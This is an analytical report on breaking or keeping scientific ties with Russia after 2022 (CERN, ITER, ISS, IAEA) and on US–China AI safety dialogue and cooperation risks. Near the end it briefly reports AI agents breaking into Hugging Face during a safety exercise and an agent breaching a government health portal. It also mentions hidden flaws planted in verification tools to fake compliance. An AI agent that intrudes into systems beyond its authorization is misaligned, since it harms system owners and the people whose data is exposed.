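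Together, these arguments make a serious case against the break. It did definite harm to research and to many people who opposed the war, while its benefits are mostly symbolic or unproven.

The argument that scientific ties keep channels of communication open is a better reason for continued contact between people than for keeping every institutional agreement. In Ellis's example, diplomats used CERN as a place to meet, which they could still do without an agreement covering institutes in Protvino and Novosibirsk. Pugwash was a discussion forum and did not need joint experiments.

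The continuing war does not prove that sanctions failed, just as the invasion does not prove that more than fifty years of cooperation with CERN failed. Jung himself promises only modest results from contact, borrowing the conductor Daniel Barenboim's remark that his orchestra would not bring peace but could bring understanding.

The ISC's principle protects individuals better than institutions. A physicist's right to take part in science does not give the Kurchatov Institute a right to an agreement with CERN, although experimental physicists usually need an institute's support. Petersen and Verkhratsky also found the ISC's first statement evasive, because it expressed dismay at "military offensives" without mentioning that Russia had invaded.

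CERN has grown from 23 to 25 member states since the vote in 2023, so European governments have not visibly lost trust in it. But the warning was mainly about other continents, where it is too early to tell.

Sonja Brentjes, a historian of science who also contributed to the collection, objects to how the German organisations reached their decision. She quotes Joybrato Mukherjee, then president of the DAAD, who wrote that its foreign science policy had to be in line with the overall strategy of the German government and the EU. Brentjes thinks this conflicts with the freedom of science in Germany's constitution. An organisation is free to agree with its government, but she has a point about individual researchers, who lost joint projects without being asked.

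### What Ukrainian scientists want

Ukrainian scientists reply that science was not open to everyone on equal terms in the first place. Hryn'ova cites a 2024 UNESCO report that Russian attacks had damaged over 30% of Ukraine's research infrastructure. Russia has also taken over observatories, institutes and universities in the occupied territories, and its military now uses a radio telescope in Crimea. If other countries treat both sides alike, Russian institutes keep their international partners as well as the facilities seized from Ukrainian colleagues.

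*An open letter from scientists of Ukraine and diaspora* (2023) argued that neutrality in an unprovoked war can amount to tacit support for the aggressor. It urged scientists to walk out of talks by organisations affiliated with Russia. It said that cooperation could return in peacetime, but that peace required Russia to withdraw completely from Ukraine's internationally recognised territory.

The campaign intensified after the drone strike on Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences in September 2026. The next day, the academy declared that there could be "no science above politics" when science is under attack, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyiv academy urges scientists to cut Russia ties after drone strike* (2026). LB.ua reports that the academy asked scientists abroad not to resume or legitimise institutional cooperation while Russia is waging war. In their October letter, the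 ministries also demanded that people employed at Russian institutes stop serving as journal editors.

These demands are broader than what most Western institutions did, but they have become fairer in one respect. The March 2022 petition called on publishers to shut Russian citizens out of scientific databases and on journals to remove them as editors, whereas the ministries' letter applies only to people affiliated with Russian institutions.

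The demand to remove editors is easiest to defend in particular cases. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, is under British sanctions but still edits two journals distributed by Springer Nature, according to tportal. Refusing complicity is reason enough to remove him, but a much weaker reason to remove a botanist in Tomsk who has never endorsed the war.

Rejecting all papers from Russian institutes is harder to justify. The authors already know what is in their paper, so rejecting it keeps that knowledge from everyone else. A rejection does deny the institute some prestige, and prestige is a large part of Hryn'ova's concern. She complains that a UNESCO conference in Paris in July 2026 gave JINR its own session, and that the institute was prominent that month at a major physics conference in Brazil. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, sees such appearances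 as "soft power". "Nobody noticed," he told United24 Media (*Russian Missile-Tied Institute Faces Scrutiny After Sponsoring Physics Conference in Brazil*). Organisers could refuse JINR's sponsorship and still let its physicists present their results.

### Gerson Sher and the charge of inconsistency

Gerson Sher, who had run programmes for Eastern Europe at the US National Science Foundation, supported the break despite having spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later its successor states. He told Physics Today that he believed "passionately in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy", but that this, unlike the Cold War, was "a hot war". He expected relationships to resume when the war ended. He also thought scientists should boycott the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) if Putin was discussing with it how it could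 help the war effort.

Sher's distinction makes sense if the main purpose of scientific contact is to stop a rivalry from turning into a war. Once Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities, contact had failed to do that, and any help to the Russian military could cost lives within months. But contact might still help prevent escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, which the Science4Peace Forum feared most.

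In *On CERN and Russia*, a letter to Physics Today, the Austrian researcher Rindler-Daller (2025) asked why CERN had not stopped working with the United States over the wars in Vietnam or Iraq, with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan, or with France over Libya. She suspected that Europeans did not care about wars elsewhere, or did not dare to boycott certain countries. Ellis notes that before 2022 CERN had imposed scientific sanctions only on Yugoslavia, under the UN embargo.

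One reply is that CERN owed more to Ukraine, an associate member, than to Iraq or Vietnam. The German organisations had no comparable obligation.

A broader reply is that CERN may have been wrong not to act in earlier wars. Someone who thinks the invasion of Iraq deserved a similar response can call for more consistency without wanting to restore ties with Russia. Acting over Iraq would have been politically difficult, however, because Britain took part in the invasion and the Council would have had to punish a member state.

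Inconsistency weakens the case for the break as a protest more than the case for it as a security measure. European governments that want to keep knowledge from an army that threatens them need not treat every army alike. But if a protest only targets rivals, scientists in other parts of the world may see it as loyalty to an alliance.

Requiring a Security Council decision, as in the Yugoslav case, would make the rule more impartial on paper. But Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France each have a veto there, so the rule would exempt the countries best able to wage large wars. *A Science4Peace initiative* proposes cooperation among all countries "committed to the United Nations charter". The CERN Council had condemned the invasion as a violation of that charter, so on a strict reading the proposal could itself exclude Russia.

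A vote of the UN General Assembly would be a more workable test, since no country has a veto there. The Assembly deplored the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it had also deplored the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan in 1980, so by this test CERN should have considered a break in 1980 too.

### The exclusion of German scientists after 1918

The longest earlier break in Western science began after the First World War. Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegates from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels and founded the International Research Council. The council controlled new international unions for the sciences. As the historian Robert Fox explains, its guiding principle was to exclude Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire from these unions.

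The exclusion was harsher than most of the 2022 measures. Individual scientists from these countries could not attend the unions' meetings or join their collaborations, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace. One hundred years of IUPAP*. The new organisations' only official languages were French and English.

After the First World War, the Allied academies boycotted German scientists. Their stated reason, which resembles later complaints about the Russian rectors, was that prominent German scholars had signed a manifesto in 1914, "To the Civilized World!". It denied German war guilt and war crimes and glorified German militarism, as *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* recounts. The academies also wanted to stop Germany from regaining its pre-war dominance in science.

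The boycott lasted from 1919 to 1926. Academies from neutral countries had joined the Council and pressed for change, and scientists increasingly evaded the rule in private. Mathematicians objected openly. At their 1924 congress in Canada, the American delegation appealed for an end to the exclusions, with British, Italian, Dutch and Scandinavian support, according to *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture*. Relations between France and Germany were improving by then. The Council revoked the exclusion at an extraordinary meeting in the summer of 1926, and Germany joined the League of Nations the same year. Mathematicians from the excluded countries could attend the next congress, in Bologna in 1928.

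The Allied academies achieved some of what they wanted. They built international organisations under their own leadership and reduced the role of the German language. But they did not stop German science. In 1925, with the exclusion still in force, Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues in Göttingen worked out the first complete version of quantum mechanics. The boycott ended because governments had made peace, without German scholars having to retract the manifesto.

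Historians associate the boycott with a peace settlement that left lasting resentment. Siegmund-Schultze (2011) describes the Council's founding as one consequence of the Treaty of Versailles, and writes that the treaty's defects arguably helped perpetuate prejudice and hostility. That judgement is about the whole treaty, and it would be unfair to blame the academies for most of the harm.

The comparison with Russia is limited because the Allies began their boycott after the fighting had stopped, so they could not have hoped to weaken an army in the field or help end the war. The comparison is more useful as a guide to how such a break ends. Albert Einstein reported in 1926 that the German government wanted to restore scientific ties but had to move cautiously to avoid alarming conservative German scholars. The German academies then stayed out of the Council despite a special invitation.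 Sher may be right that relationships will resume when the war in Ukraine ends, but individual Russian physicists could return to joint experiments long before institutes run by people like Kovalchuk want new agreements.

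## Which cooperation on shared projects and shared dangers continued?

Russia is still a full partner in ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and Russians and Americans kept running the International Space Station together. The International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated with Russian officials over the safety of a nuclear power plant that Russian troops had seized. Other joint work ended, including work on a European Mars mission that relied on Russian hardware.

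### ITER's treaty

ITER dates to a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. It is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can produce energy on a large scale. The partners are the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and Russia 9.1%, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, which summarises the September 2026 report by Euronews.

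ITER's partners contribute mostly by delivering parts. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022) put the total budget at €35–40 billion, so Russia's share would be worth over €3 billion. That is about sixty times the value of the equipment Russia had promised for CERN's upgrade.

The partners signed the ITER Agreement, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, in Paris on 21 November 2006. It took effect in 2007 for an initial 35 years, until 2042. A party may withdraw after ten years but still owes its share of the construction cost. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a party. Adding one would require a unanimous recommendation from ITER's council and ratification by every party, so Russia could block it. Ending the agreement also requires every party's consent.

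Europe cannot leave ITER either, because any party "other than the Host Party" may withdraw, and the host is Euratom. CERN only had to wait for a five-year contract to expire, but the EU will have no such opportunity before the 2040s.

The White House faced a similar obstacle when it decided in June 2022 to wind down research ties with Russia. It lacked the authority to do so at ITER because Russia is a founding member, Ambrose explained in an article for the American Physical Society. Membership also gives Russia a say in other countries' ties to the project. When Britain considered a new formal relationship with ITER in 2023, it needed Russia's agreement, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

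### The Russian components

Russia built one of the six large ring-shaped magnets that shape and control ITER's plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place. The magnet is nine metres wide and weighs 200 tons. *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022) reports that the magnet left St Petersburg by ship on 1 November 2022. Russia also supplies gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with high-frequency waves, upper ports for the vacuum vessel, and equipment to protect the magnets' power supply. Rosatom puts the total at 25 systems.

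Replacing these parts would be slow because they have to fit components made elsewhere. An ITER spokesperson told Euronews that the ring-magnet system alone combines contributions from Europe, Russia and China.

ITER's dependence on Russian parts presumably shrinks as they arrive. Russia could have withheld the magnet in 2022, but it has since been delivered and would be hard to take back. ITER will still need spare parts and expertise, but once it has all 25 systems, the treaty may be a bigger obstacle to a break than the need for Russian hardware.

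### The sanctions exemption

*Council Regulation (EU) 2022/576* (2022) banned support under EU, Euratom or national programmes for Russian bodies that are mostly publicly owned or under public control, but it exempted intergovernmental cooperation in space programmes and under the ITER Agreement. Without the exemption, European officials could have broken the law if Euratom's money had benefited a Russian state institute through ITER.

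In *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes*, the Italian sanctions lawyers Grigolli and Piacentini (2023) distinguish two kinds of exemption. An exception applies without anyone's permission, while a derogation requires a national authority to approve the transaction. ITER has an exception to the ban on public support. A European organisation that relies on this exception must judge for itself whether its work qualifies, and bears the risk of being wrong.

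A European laboratory would need a licence to export a restricted vacuum pump to a Russian fusion institute. It could apply on the grounds of civil nuclear cooperation, but Grigolli and Piacentini complain that the EU has not clearly defined which activities count as civil. One Russian nuclear research centre that they thought might seem civilian is on the EU's list of military users.

Transport caused more trouble than funding. The April 2022 regulation closed EU ports to Russian-flagged ships, with possible exceptions for goods "strictly necessary for the functioning of civil nuclear capabilities". It is doubtful whether a magnet for an unfinished experimental reactor would qualify.

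In July 2022, Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, which manages Europe's contribution to ITER, told a conference that some Russian shipments were stuck and would most likely delay the project. An ITER spokesman replied that the conflict had had "remarkably little effect". Russia had been due to deliver the magnet that spring, so the delivery was at least several months late. Science|Business later reported that deliveries by land continued, with delays of weeks. ITER already had a long history of delays from other causes, so it is hard to measure how much the war added.

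### Criticism in 2026

Olena Lapenko, who works on security for the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, attacked the exemption in January 2026 in *The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026). She argues that ITER gives Russian institutes knowledge of superconductors, cryogenics and other technologies with possible military uses, and says some of those institutes also work for Russia's defence sector. She adds that the legal immunities of an international organisation make sanctions harder to enforce. DiXi Group itself goes further and warns that Russia could use these immunities to get round sanctions.

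Lapenko does not identify any ITER technology that has been used in a weapon. Russia also contributes knowledge, having long been a leader in fusion research and a key supplier of superconducting material for the magnets. But her concern is reasonable because the agreement requires the partners to share, on equal terms, the information they generate. The agreement allows members to use ITER technology only for peaceful purposes, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a Russian defence institute was complying.

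The agreement gives Europe an option short of expelling Russia. Under Article 20, no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology in breach of its own export controls, so the EU could withhold a sensitive item while Russia remained a member. In March 2022, according to Science|Business, European Commission official Jan Panek had pointed to another option, limiting the use of Russian companies for Europe's own deliveries.

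Lapenko sees CERN's break as proof that institutions can act if they are willing. She acknowledges that CERN and ITER have different legal frameworks, but underestimates how much the difference matters. The other six ITER partners could not remove Russia under the existing treaty, however willing they were.

Her argument is stronger against a cooperation agreement that ITER signed with the Kurchatov Institute in 2026. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, and Mikhail Kovalchuk signed it in St Petersburg on 4 June. It covers joint research, exchange of scientific information, training of young scientists and joint supervision of doctoral students, according to ITER (2026). During the same visit, the institute made Barabaschi an honorary doctor. The institute is under American and Ukrainian sanctions, and CERN had excluded it 18 months before the signing.

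Russian delegations visited ITER the following month. The Kurchatov Institute's director, Iuliia Diakova, arrived on 15 July to discuss the new agreement. The next day, the science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a 20-person delegation that included a Rosatom research director and Grigory Trubnikov, the head of JINR. Falkov called the project "a unique space of trust" (ITER, 2026).

The work could help the reactor, for example by studying plasma disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, and runaway electrons, which can damage the machine. The Kurchatov Institute has relevant experience because in 1954 it assembled the first tokamak, the type of machine ITER will be. But CERN could also have cited useful expertise when deciding whether to keep Russian institutes.

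Andrea Wechsler, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Commission should examine whether the new cooperation fits the EU's policy towards Russia. She wanted a full security review of Russia's role and a plan to avoid new technological dependence, but opposed isolating Russian researchers and students. ITER's spokesperson answered that Russia is a member and that all the project's activities comply with applicable law.

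Wechsler had raised the subject before, in May 2025, when she and two other members asked the Commission whether it would phase out its dependence on Russia at ITER. One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, conceded in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025) that excluding one party was practically impossible without endangering the whole project. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that there was no expulsion procedure.

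These answers explain why Russia is still a member, but not why ITER signed a new training agreement with an institute run by Kovalchuk. The treaty does not appear to require one, and ITER could have kept accepting Russian components without it.

### The space station and the Mars rover

Cooperation on the International Space Station was much more urgent than on a reactor still under construction, because people were living on the station. The American side supplied most of its electricity, and the Russian side had the main engines for raising its orbit, which slowly decays because of drag from the thin air at that altitude. In early 2022, neither side could easily have run the station alone.

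The American astronaut Mark Vande Hei was aboard the International Space Station when Russia invaded Ukraine, and he was due to return on a Russian Soyuz capsule. He landed in Kazakhstan with two Russian cosmonauts on 30 March 2022.

In July 2022, the American and Russian space agencies agreed to fly Americans on Soyuz and Russians on American capsules, so that a problem with either vehicle would not leave the station without someone trained to run its American or Russian segment. In December, the Soyuz that had brought Frank Rubio and two cosmonauts to the station sprang a coolant leak. NASA prepared a place for Rubio in a SpaceX capsule in case of an emergency, and Russia launched an empty Soyuz as a replacement on 24 February 2023.

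Russia threatened several times to leave the International Space Station partnership. In July 2022, the new head of Roscosmos said it would do so after 2024, but Russia later committed to staying until 2028. The partners expect to decommission the station by 2031, according to SPARC's *Space and sanctions*, so the station will not be a lasting reason to work together.

Other space projects ended quickly. Two days after the invasion, Roscosmos suspended launches from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana and withdrew its staff in response to EU sanctions, according to Reuters' *Russia suspends cooperation with Europe on space launches from French Guiana* (2022). The European Space Agency (ESA) pulled out of three Russian Moon missions, citing Russia's aggression and the sanctions, according to Ukrinform's *European Space Agency suspends cooperation with Russia on lunar programs*.

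ESA's largest loss was ExoMars, a mission to send a rover to Mars in September 2022 using a Russian rocket and landing platform. ESA suspended the cooperation in March and ended it in July. The EU had exempted intergovernmental space programmes from some of its restrictions, such as the ban on public support, but the exemption did not oblige ESA to continue.

Europe depended on Russia to land its rover, as NASA depended on Russia to keep the station in orbit, but ESA could put the rover into storage. It resumed the programme without Russia in April 2024 and now plans to launch in 2028, six years late. The delay set back scientists who had built instruments for the rover, but it did not put anyone in danger.

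### Nuclear safety in a war zone

In March 2022, Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. An accident there could have spread radioactive material across borders, and making the plant safer required dealing with the Russians who controlled it.

The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that promotes nuclear safety and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, therefore talked to Russia. Its director-general, Rafael Grossi, met Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, in Kaliningrad on 1 April 2022. An IAEA team reached the plant that September, and the agency then kept a rotating group of experts there. In October 2025, it arranged local ceasefires so workers could repair power lines. The plant needs outside electricity to cool its nuclear fuel even when its reactors are shut down.

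Ukraine wanted international experts at the plant, but insisted that the plant was Ukrainian and that Russia must leave. The agency's contact with Rosatom is therefore much easier to defend than joint research that Ukrainians asked other countries to end. The agency could discuss cooling and power lines with Likhachev without accepting Russia's claim to the plant.

Russia's role in the IAEA's other work is harder to defend on safety grounds. Lapenko objects to Rosatom experts joining missions that review whether a country is ready to build nuclear power plants. She argues that these missions help Rosatom win customers, such as Egypt, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. The timing weakens her claim, at least for Egypt, which agreed to buy Russian reactors in 2015, four years before its review mission. A country already interested in Russian reactors may also be more likely to welcome Russian experts.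 But she does not need to prove that the missions cause sales to object to a conflict of interest, since a supplier should not help assess its own potential customers.

### The precedent of 1980

The US National Academy of Sciences once cut exchanges with Soviet scientists in a dispute over Andrei Sakharov, then opened talks with some of them about nuclear weapons. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights. The US academy elected him a foreign associate in 1973. That August, forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences denounced him in a public letter. Philip Handler, the US academy's president, warned his Soviet counterpart that scientific cooperation would suffer if the authorities silenced Sakharov.

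In January 1980, a month after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet authorities exiled Sakharov to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. In February, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension. It let visits by individual scientists continue and left Americans to decide whether to take part.

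Later in 1980, the American academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Its first chairman was the physicist Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology, and its members included Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford. By 1981, the committee was holding talks with a group from the Soviet Academy, with which the American academy had suspended symposia. The Soviet participants came to include the physicists Roald Sagdeev and Evgeny Velikhov. Velikhov also helped shape ITER.

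Judging by its actions, the American academy seems to have treated the two kinds of contact as serving different interests. A joint chemistry symposium was a benefit it could withhold in protest with little risk to anyone. Refusing to talk about missiles would have harmed Americans as much as Soviets, because a nuclear war would have killed people on both sides.

One objection to the talks was that they gave legitimacy to an academy whose members had helped persecute Sakharov. But arms-control talks needed Soviet participants who understood weapons and had access to their leaders, and such people were likely to belong to the establishment. Velikhov later advised Gorbachev, so the Americans had found someone with influence, although that does not show that the talks changed Soviet policy.

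Suspending the symposia did not quickly help Sakharov, who stayed in Gorky until Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. The two academies signed a new cooperation agreement that year.

### Unofficial arms-control talks after 2022

The American academy's committee kept up its dialogue with Russian scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is unclear how much of that dialogue, or of Russian participation in the Pugwash conferences, continued after February 2022. Participants in such talks often promise confidentiality, so a lack of announcements does not show that they stopped meeting.

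After the invasion, the United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia. A year later, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Unofficial contacts became more useful because the governments had fewer official ways to explain what they were doing.

The institutional freezes still allowed some of these contacts. People attend Pugwash meetings as individuals, and the EU exempted "people-to-people contacts" from its ban on public support for Russian state bodies. A European academy could presumably have paid for an arms-control workshop with Russian experts if none of them was personally sanctioned and they could get visas.

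Russian participants faced another obstacle from March 2026, when their science ministry began vetting foreign invitations. The experts who pass may be mainly those the authorities trust. They could still explain Russian positions but might be less candid about disagreements in Moscow.

### What kept cooperation alive

The table sorts the main cases by three possible reasons for continuing. "Treaty obligation" means the agreement gave the partners no easy way to exclude Russia.

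| Case | Treaty obligation | Physical dependence | Shared danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's membership of ITER | Yes | Yes, but probably shrinking | No | Continued |
| ITER's agreement with the Kurchatov Institute | No | No | No | Signed in 2026 |
| International Space Station | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the crew | Continued |
| ExoMars | No | Yes | No | Ended |
| IAEA contacts over Zaporizhzhia | No | No | Yes | Continued |
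| American–Soviet academy talks | No | No | Yes | Opened during the suspension |

Treaty obligation best explains why cooperation with Russia on ITER continued, because it would probably keep Russia in the project even after the last Russian component arrives. But a treaty cannot force a country to cooperate. Russia suspended New START even though it was a binding treaty about an obvious shared danger.

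Partners' physical dependence on each other seems to protect a project only when a break would immediately endanger people or destroy something the partners cannot do without. On the space station, a break could have left astronauts without a safe way home. Physical dependence did not save ExoMars or eROSITA, the German telescope that needed a Russian satellite.

The reason for contact over a shared danger is strongest when the other side controls part of it. Rosatom was in charge at Zaporizhzhia, and Soviet leaders had the missiles, so nobody else could replace them in the talks. Climate change is also a shared danger, but the German organisations made no exception for climate research. The EU exempted climate programmes from its ban on public support, but specifically excluded research and innovation from that exemption. Governments may have thought they could study the climate without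 Russian institutes, although Russia has much of the Arctic's permafrost.

None of the three explanations fits ITER's agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. ITER chose to sign it, probably because it wanted the institute's expertise and good relations with a member state. The explanations also fit poorly with CERN's agreement with JINR, which survived because too few governments voted to end it.

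## When would AI safety engagement with a rival become unacceptable?

AI safety engagement with a rival state becomes unacceptable when the law forbids it, when it would give the rival's military something useful, or when its main effect is to lend prestige to an institution that supports an attack on another country. A new war would be a good reason to stop public cooperation with the rival's institutions, but a poor reason to close a channel for warning each other about accidents. These are inferences from the Russian case. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions ITER and the International Space Station as examples of why rivals cooperate, not of when they should stop.

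### Engagement in late 2026

Scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where they draft joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park in England, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

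The fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its participants warned that within a year, attackers with little technical skill and no government backing would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. They asked governments to work together to prevent this, and expected the misuse of AI in biology to become a similar problem soon afterwards.

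These talks are unofficial, but some participants are not independent of their governments. The journalist Meaghan Tobin reported that some of the Chinese research institutions involved are state-funded and advise the government. Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Such connections make the talks more useful, because the scientists can take what they hear to officials, but also make it harder to treat the scientists as private individuals.

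The American and Chinese governments have made less progress. American officials went to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years.

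On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements, which differ mainly in terminology because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the American proposal for the channel did not include chip export controls. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

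Most of this has not yet been put into practice. A week after Bessent's speech, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue round promised for November took place.

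Russia seems to have little part in international AI safety engagement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI listed participants in the first IDAIS meeting from the United States, China, Britain, Europe and Canada. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, the other results were agreements on UN reform, fossil fuels and the International Criminal Court. Russian researchers may attend private meetings with unpublished guest lists. On the public evidence, Western organisers have to decide whether to start AI safety engagement with Russian institutes, and what would make them stop it with Chinese ones.

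### How the talks compare with the ties cut in 2022

Russian physicists could take home years of experience with CERN's detectors, whereas the IDAIS scientists in London spent three days writing a public statement. They may have told each other more in private, but they had little time to teach practical skills. The two governments could pass on more if they exchange methods for testing models. Some AI techniques are also much easier to copy than experimental skills, because a laboratory that learns of a new instruction for a model can try it the same afternoon.

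The prestige a partner gains depends on who meets whom, and a closed workshop for twenty researchers gives a government far less than a summit of national leaders. Although individual scientists signed the London statement, Tsinghua University put "Tsinghua experts" ahead of "global AI leaders" in its report's headline. That was a modest gain for a university that already employs a Turing Award winner. Putin gained far more in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump, Xi, and Putin Hold Historic Trilateral Summit in Shenzhen* (2026) says Russian state media showed footage of the three leaders seemingly on a loop, and calls the meeting a coup against Western attempts to isolate him.

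When the CERN agreements ended, hundreds of physicists lost access to data, and some lost their right to live near Geneva. If the IDAIS meetings stopped, probably nobody would lose a job. The people most likely to suffer would be outsiders, if a warning failed to reach someone who could have acted on it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the new channel to cover incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If one government had no way to explain the accident to the other, the other might take it for a deliberate attack. This harm could be much greater than anything the physicists suffered, but it is harder to demonstrate because nobody can count the crises that a conversation prevented.

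CERN could replace most of what Russia contributed, and the United States could do most AI safety research without China. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had overtaken Britain by 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, but most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. But American researchers cannot replace what a Chinese company knows about an accident with its own model.

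The meetings are easier to replace. IDAIS scientists met in Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, while the official dialogue had lapsed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a separate scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026. If an organiser withdrew from one series because of a partner's conduct, Chinese and Western scientists might still meet through another.

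Skills and prestige are therefore a weaker reason to cut AI safety ties with a rival than they were to cut ties at CERN, and there is more reason to keep the ties that let someone report a danger. The case for keeping ties is weaker if they become joint laboratories or shared computing projects, which would be much more like the experiments at CERN.

### Which topics could pass on capabilities

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which AI safety research rivals could do together without helping each other too much. They considered four risks. Joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might also reveal secrets, such as details of a country's computer networks, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a weakness in jointly written software.

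They then rated four areas of research for each risk:

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | A rival catches up | Secrets revealed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

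Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. If both sides already know which facts they want to check, neither needs to learn much else. The main worry is that one country could build a hidden flaw into the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

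Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The US–China channel will need such a definition, and agreeing on one should be fairly safe. An alert about a real incident could reveal much more, including how an attacker got into a system.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety experiments. The same computers could train a more capable model or one designed to do harm.

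Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance can also improve it. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon also requires specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share. Sharing tests for bias or false statements is less risky.

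In the current talks, Bessent expects to exchange methods for testing models, and the scientists in London wanted better evaluations for cyber and biological misuse. Both plans come close to the area where Bucknall and colleagues saw greater risks. But the researchers rated no risk above moderate and did not conclude that rivals should avoid the area.

The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not measure how much knowledge real projects had passed on. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio was another author, so some had an interest in finding topics that rivals could safely discuss. They published the ratings in April 2025, a year before the London participants warned of state-level cyberattacks by amateurs. If that warning is right, the techniques used in a cyber evaluation may now be more dangerous to share. The researchers also rated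 topics rather than partners, so the ratings cannot show whether a particular partner makes weapons or will gain prestige from the work.

### Danger and the safety label

People who favour talks argue that the two sides need them more as relations worsen. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without an official dialogue. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The longer Chinese text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy recommends starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, where the two governments could agree on a voluntary list of unacceptable activities.

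Recent accidents support this view. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Agents that can do this by accident can also breach systems in a rival state. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Officials could hardly set this up in the first week of a war, which is a strong reason to build the channel beforehand and keep it open.

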